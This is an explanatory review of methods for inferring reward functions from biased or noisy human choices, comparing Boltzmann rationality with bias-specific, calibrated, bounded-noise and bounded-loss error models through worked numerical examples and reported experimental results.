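Ghosal and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about Boltzmann rationality. They gave simulated people some of the same biases and compared three learners. One used the Boltzmann model with the default β of 1, another used a β fitted in a calibration phase with known rewards, and the third was given the true bias. They measured regret, the reward a robot loses by acting on the inferred reward function.

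Fitting β reduced regret when people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or too pessimistic. In many cases, the learner that knew the true bias still did much better than the one with the fitted β.

These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues because the two papers make different comparisons. Chan and colleagues compare a Boltzmann learner with one that knows the bias, and the Boltzmann learner does much worse. Ghosal and colleagues compare two Boltzmann learners, and the one with the fitted β usually does better. Knowing the bias works best in both papers.

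The assumed β also differs. Suppose a learner is initially undecided between a gap of 1 and a gap of −1. One vote for the worse answer changes the odds by a factor of exp(β), which is 22,000 at β = 10 but only 2.7 at β = 1. A learner with a high β soon becomes sure of a false conclusion and incurs a very high log loss. A learner with β = 0 ignores the votes and keeps its initial beliefs. Fitting a low β to biased people therefore helps mainly by making the learner more cautious, as happened when Alice's last-minute paper led the learner to assume more noise.

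For this reason, Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when setting β. Even if the person never errs, a low β leaves the true reward function among the best-fitting ones. But a low β can be a disadvantage when the learner chooses what to ask. In one simulation, people were much more reliable in comparisons than in demonstrations, and a learner that assumed β = 1 for both picked less useful questions.

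If a bias reverses most of a person's choices, caution in the form of a low β only delays the error. In the length example, the longer answer leads by about 46 votes in every 100, so even with β = 0.1, 100 votes multiply the odds in favour of the wrong ranking by about 100. Predicting choices well doesn't guarantee that the inferred values are right either. Ghosal and colleagues found that Boltzmann models could closely match the behaviour of very short-sighted people, but many different reward functions did so about equally well.

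The calibration data also have to show the bias. Suppose a developer knows the true gaps and fits β only to the 100 pairs in which the better answer is shorter. The judge is wrong more often than right on these pairs, so the best-fitting β is 0 and the learner gives those votes no weight. If the developer instead fits one β to all 1,000 pairs, the judge's 92.1% success rate gives a β of 2.45, which is higher than the true value of 2. The bias then makes the learner give the judge's votes more weight, and the learner still concludes that the shorter answers are worse.

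## Error models between random noise and the worst case

A judge who favours longer answers makes mistakes that follow a rule, and a learner that knows the rule can correct for them. Random-noise models leave out the rule, while contamination models allow so many possible rules that the learner may be able to infer little. The error models in between differ in how much the learner must assume about the bias. Some require its exact form, others require tasks or labels that reveal it, and those with the weakest assumptions require only a limit on the damage it can do.

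### Naming the bias

The most demanding approach is to build a particular bias into the model of the person and estimate only its strength. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and time inconsistency.

In one model of time inconsistency, people discount rewards hyperbolically, so a reward r that is d steps away feels worth r/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, a salad at a café is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 6. When the café is five steps away and the doughnut shop is three, the salad feels worth 1.67 and the doughnut 1.5, so the person sets off for the café. If the route passes the doughnut shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 at the door and the salad, still two steps away, only 3.3, so the person goes in.

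A Boltzmann learner concludes that this person prefers doughnuts. A learner that also considers hyperbolic discounting can use the route as evidence. If another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the starting point, someone who wanted a doughnut all along would probably have gone there. A learner can account for false beliefs in a similar way. A person who walks to a noodle bar that closed last week probably wanted noodles, but a learner that assumes people have perfect knowledge can't explain the trip that way.

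The learner starts with a list of possible biases and a prior belief about how common each is, then infers the person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Evans and his co-authors also showed the same choices to human volunteers, who attributed them to similar departures from optimal behaviour. The method fails when the real bias isn't on the list, because the learner then has to attribute the behaviour to a listed bias or to the person's values.

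Limited foresight is another bias that researchers can model explicitly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fit one reward function together with several planners that differ in how far ahead they plan. Beyond its horizon, each planner uses a learned estimate of how good a situation is. They use another model to estimate which mixture of planners best explains people's behavior in each situation, since someone may plan further ahead on an empty road than in traffic.

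The data came from 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched what people did in episodes not used to train it.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Horizon that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
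| Behaviour cloning, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modeling limited foresight improved the predictions much more than it changed the inferred values. The new reward function correlated with the standard one at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway overtaking task. Two training runs of the standard method correlated with each other at about 0.85 and 0.83 respectively, so in the highway task, changing the error model altered the reward function no more than retraining did. The estimated change in people's foresight near other cars also varied a lot between training runs in the highway task, so it is an unreliable measure of how far ahead people were looking.

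### Errors that repeat, whatever their cause

A learner can allow for consistent mistakes without knowing what causes them. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes route A four days in a row even though route B is shorter. If the learner already knows the commuter wants the shortest trip, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent.

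Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula once per person, to a whole policy π:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Each person draws one policy and keeps it, so their errors repeat. Good policies are more common than bad ones, but someone with a bad habit is likely to show it again. A second parameter, α, sets how habitual people are before reward comes into it, with lower values meaning stronger habits.

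A choice between two equally good routes illustrates the effect. At α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan use in most of their experiments, a person who has taken route A four times takes it again with probability 4.2/4.4, or about 95%. The chance that a person takes route A on each of the first four days is 37%, compared with 6% if the choices were independent. Four identical choices are therefore much weaker evidence of a preference under this model. A learner that assumes independence overestimates that evidence because it counts a single habit four times.

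The set of all policies is far too large to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network. The network takes a situation and 1,000 random numbers, which act like a personality, and produces action probabilities. They train it so that the personalities earn high rewards but behave differently from one another. They then simulate 50,000 personalities and train a second network to predict each personality's next action from its earlier actions. This method requires the reward function and a simulator, but no human data.

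In recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked* in three kitchens, the policy model predicted people's actions nearly as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on other human games, whereas Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing.

That comparison makes Boltzmann rationality look worse than it is. Players stood still most of the time, so a model could score well by predicting they would do nothing. When the researchers removed these moments, Boltzmann rationality did better, but the policy model and cloning still beat it. The policy model's most likely action was correct slightly less often than cloning's.

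The researchers gave the model the true reward and left inferring an unknown reward to future work. That would probably be difficult when people share an error, because the model assumes that each person's errors repeat but are independent of other people's. If every annotator mistakenly favours longer answers, their agreement would be a coincidence under the model, which becomes less plausible with each new annotator. The learner would eventually infer that longer answers are better.

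### Why a learner can't discover the bias from behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't discover people's biases from behaviour alone. They also show why looking for the shortest explanation doesn't help.

Suppose we measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation consists of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Adding one fixed instruction to the program, "run the planner on the reward function", makes it produce the behaviour itself. The shortest program for the behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any explanation of it.

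A few extra lines turn the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour into an explanation of it, in which the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. This explanation is almost as short as any can be, but it describes someone who wants to do exactly what they did, mistakes included. Another short explanation has a planner that ignores rewards and a person who wants nothing. An accurate account of the person's values and biases would probably be longer than either.

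To separate a person's errors from their values, the learner needs information from outside the behaviour. If it knows that a driver wanted the shortest route and sees the driver take a longer one, it can reject the explanation that every action was intended. From tasks with known rewards, the learner can infer the person's planner, which is how they turn goals into actions, and then use it to interpret their behaviour in other tasks.

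In the length example, a developer could measure the judge's preference for length by using questions with checkable answers to compare the true gap with the one the votes imply. The learner can then correct for that preference elsewhere, provided the judge gives length the same weight when comparing, say, two letters of condolence, which the developer can't tell from the checkable questions.

### Learning the bias from known rewards

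Shah and colleagues turned this idea into a method with two versions. The first trains a neural network to imitate a planner on tasks with known rewards. In a new task, the learner keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network reproduces the person's behaviour. The second assumes people are close to optimal but doesn't need known rewards. It starts with a network trained to plan well, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

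Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned only approximately, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. Each training task comes with some recorded behaviour and the true reward for a sample of situations. The network learns to predict those rewards by minimising the squared error. For a new task, it needs only the behaviour.

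With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predicted reward provably approaches the average of all reward functions that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by how likely each one is. A policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so the best policy for this average also has the highest expected reward. The result holds however irrational the behaviour is, but new behaviour has to come from the same distribution as the training data.

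Most of the tests used a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. On a scale where 0 means no progress towards the goal and 1 means reaching it, the method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward. Standard imitation methods scored 0 or less.

In another test, the arm circled around the wrong position. The table shows how the results depended on the amount of training data.

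| Training tasks | Situations with known rewards per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Trained on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Consistent errors did less harm than random ones. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, a learner that has seen the pattern before can infer the goal exactly, while a very noisy arm leaves the learner uncertain about the goal. When the method failed, the cause was usually missing data. The network sometimes predicted high rewards in situations that the training data didn't cover, and the robot acted to obtain them.

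Schwarzer and colleagues also used the grid-world tests from Shah and colleagues' earlier work, with 5,000 examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. Their method matched or beat the older one for every type of biased demonstrator, but the demonstrators in all of these tests were programs. Collecting the same data from people would require many tasks in which researchers know what each person wants, and such tasks are hardest to create for values like tone or fairness.

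### Lowering β for suspicious votes

When nobody knows the true rewards, a learner can still give less weight to votes that look biased. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability, D, that the answer an annotator chose reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β separately for each vote:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. On the larger of the two datasets, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so a vote with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002.

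The score has to depend on the chosen answer. In one comparison, the score measured only how likely each question was to trigger a bias, which lowered β for right and wrong votes alike. The trained model gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. When the score depended on the chosen answer, the model was correct 54.6% of the time.

Lowering β can weaken a biased vote but can't reverse it. If the chosen answer leads by a reward gap of Δ, the vote pushes the gap further in that answer's favour with a strength of β/(1 + exp(βΔ)). This strength is positive for any β above zero and equals β/2 when the gap is zero. If three biased votes with the same β oppose one correct vote, the correct answer wins only if their β is less than a third of the correct vote's.

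With β values of 0.05 and 0.95, the fitted gap is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer, whereas a fixed β of 1 gives −1.1. But the size of the gap depends mostly on the language model's scores. As the β of the biased votes approaches zero, only the correct vote still has any influence, and the gap grows without limit. The method can therefore restore the right ranking, but the gap doesn't measure how much better the correct answer is.

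Horter and colleagues used two datasets of questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases. The researchers turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a typical biased one. They created the votes themselves rather than collecting them from annotators, by default giving each question three votes for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

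They fitted a reward model to these votes and used it to train Mistral 7B, a small language model. Before training, Mistral 7B answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly. The next table shows its accuracy after training.

| Biased votes per correct vote | Fixed β of 1 | β that varies with suspected bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, with three biased votes for every correct one, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. It scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, that difference wasn't statistically significant.

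The gains depended on whether the language model could recognise the bias. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 points for all 21 biases that the model detected more than 85% of the time. It rose by at most one point for the four biases that the model detected less than 55% of the time.

The method also used labelled data. The paper describes choosing k and θ by how well different values separated correct answers from biased ones on validation questions. On CogBias, the method used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse language model scores that pointed the wrong way. Such labels are fairly easy to get when questions have textbook answers, but harder to get when annotators are judging tone.

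A detector that flags too many votes could create a new bias. In the length example, the longer answer really is better in 900 of the 1,000 pairs, and the judge chooses it 99.3% of the time. Suppose a detector flags every vote for a longer answer with D = 0.6 and gives full weight to every vote for a shorter one. In 1,000 votes on such pairs, the 993 correct ones would have a combined weight of about 2.5, compared with about 7 for the seven mistakes. The learner would then rate the shorter answers as better. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a related risk of paternalism, since the method lets a language model discount what people said they preferred.

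### Correcting a biased source with a trusted sample

With a small set of reliable labels, researchers can measure a bias instead of guessing where it occurs. Suppose ordinary annotators prefer the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs, and experts then check a random sample of 100 of them. In that sample, the annotators chose the longer answer 72 times and the experts 62 times. Subtracting the 10-point difference from 70% gives a corrected share of 60%.

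This correction works for any bias, without a model of its cause, but it assumes that the experts are right and that their sample represents the whole dataset. The small sample also limits its precision. If the experts and annotators disagree on 20 of the 100 pairs, the standard error of the correction is about 4.4 points, and another million ordinary votes wouldn't reduce it.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Applied to vote shares, their method averages the corrected and uncorrected estimates and gives the corrected one a weight of

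a = B² / (B² + v),

where B is the bias of the cheap labels and v is the sampling variance of the corrected estimate. This formula assumes an unlimited supply of cheap labels.

With a standard error of 4.4 points and a true bias of 10, a is 0.84 and the typical error is 4.0 points. If the bias is only 2 points, a is 0.17 and the typical error is 1.8 points, compared with 4.4 with the full correction and 2.0 with no correction. So the method helps most when the bias is small. A fraction 1 − a of the bias always remains, however many cheap labels the learner has.

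In practice B and v are unknown, so the learner adjusts the correction during training. It also corrects the gradient at each step rather than a vote share. In experiments, Frankel and colleagues treated human preferences as the trusted labels and AI models as the cheap, biased source. They kept 5% of the human labels in a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and used four AI models to label the rest. The table shows how often the resulting reward model agreed with people on new pairs.

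| AI labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Partial correction did best every time. In the last row, the AI labeller agrees with people half the time, which is no better than a coin flip, yet adding its labels improved accuracy by five points. Part of the advantage may therefore come from something other than information in the AI labels, such as smoother training.

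The same calculation could correct ordinary annotators' labels using labels from experts, though Frankel and colleagues did not test this. It can't remove a bias that the trusted labels share. If the experts also favour longer answers, the corrected labels will still favour them.

### Flip rates that vary but stay below one half

A learner with no trusted labels can still assume that each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the flip rate can vary between comparisons in any pattern, as long as it never exceeds a limit below one half. Unlike a single flip rate, this model covers annotators who are careful about medical questions and careless about poetry.

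If careful voters would mostly choose the better answer, this assumption is enough to recover the ranking from a large number of votes, but it gives only a range for the reward gap. Suppose 70% of recorded votes favour A, careful voters follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and the flip rate is at most 0.2. The gap is then between 0.85 and 1.61. Flips can only move a lopsided vote towards an even split, so the true gap can't be smaller than the one calculated directly from the recorded votes. Under contamination, the gap could also be smaller, because bad votes can add to a majority.

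This flexibility makes inconsistent results easier to explain. In the earlier example, with votes of 70% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 75% for A over C, a flip rate of 22.5% on the last pair alone would account for the mismatch with the Boltzmann model. As with contamination, the learner would then attribute the mismatch to bad votes even if the voters were careful and the Boltzmann model was wrong.

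A limit close to one half also makes learning slow. If careful voters all agree and 45% of votes flip, the recorded votes split 55–45 on average, and the majority of 100 votes favours the wrong answer about 13% of the time. The assumption fails once a bias makes wrong votes outnumber right ones. For example, the judge who favours length is wrong on 73% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better.

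### Limiting how much people lose

Another approach assumes a limit on how much reward people lose through mistakes, instead of on how often they make them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible reward by at most a stated amount, written s here. The learner keeps every reward function under which everyone's behaviour stays within this limit.

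Suppose someone chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and their average loss can be at most s = 0.3. If A is better by Δ, they lose 0.3Δ on average, so Δ can be at most 1. If B is better by Δ, they lose 0.7Δ on average, so Δ can be at most 0.43. The reward gap in A's favour is therefore between −0.43 and 1. A second person who chooses A 90% of the time, with the same limit, gives a range of −0.33 to 3. Only gaps between −0.33 and 1 fall within both ranges.

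Because this calculation doesn't use the Boltzmann model or assume that most choices are right, it can allow for a systematic bias that causes frequent but small mistakes. The judge who favours length loses about 0.08 points per comparison on average, so a limit of 0.1 keeps the true reward function in the set. But the reward function that overvalues length also stays in the set, and more judges with the same bias won't remove it, so the method needs people who make different kinds of mistakes.

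The researchers tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could move a traveller to another square. In one version, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, so nobody was close to optimal. They measured how much the best policy appeared to lose under the inferred reward function, where 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of a maximum entropy method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

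The maximum entropy method pools all the demonstrations, so the 19 people who don't know about a portal can outweigh the one who does. The new method has to satisfy each person's limit separately. A test with a language model gave similar results. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The model trained with the new method preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one about 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for guessing.

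A set of reward functions isn't enough to determine what a machine should do. A function that gives everything the same reward, for example, always satisfies the limits, because nobody can lose anything under it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore choose the function under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy that the researchers know or assume to be bad.

The method also depends on the stated limits. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function, while one that is too high excludes very little. The limits have to be in the same units as the rewards, so the learner needs to fix the scale in advance. When nobody knows the limits, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

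### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone find out what they like, such as a viewer trying different film genres. The observer sees the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoyed each film.

One of their models assumes only that the person learns well enough for the average loss from choosing something other than the best option to shrink towards zero. The observer can then guess that the person's most recent choice is the best one. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 point more than the person's own. For example, if the viewer loses 100 points over 10,000 films, the observer loses at most 101.

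No method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards themselves under this model, because someone who settles on thrillers may behave exactly the same whether thrillers are slightly or much better than comedies.

In the other model, the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that gradually approach the true rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can recover the rewards, up to an added constant, by finding rewards that would produce the observed choice frequencies. Suppose a viewer with β = 1 splits the first 100 choices evenly between thrillers and comedies, then chooses thrillers 70% of the time. After 200 choices, thrillers make up 60% of the total, so the observer estimates a reward gap of 0.41. After 10,000 choices, they make up 69.8%, and the estimate is 0.84, close to the correct 0.85.

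Both models assume that experience corrects people's mistakes. This is plausible for films, because viewers find out whether they enjoyed what they chose. An annotator who prefers a fluent but false answer may never discover the error, so repeating the task thousands of times wouldn't make the votes more accurate.
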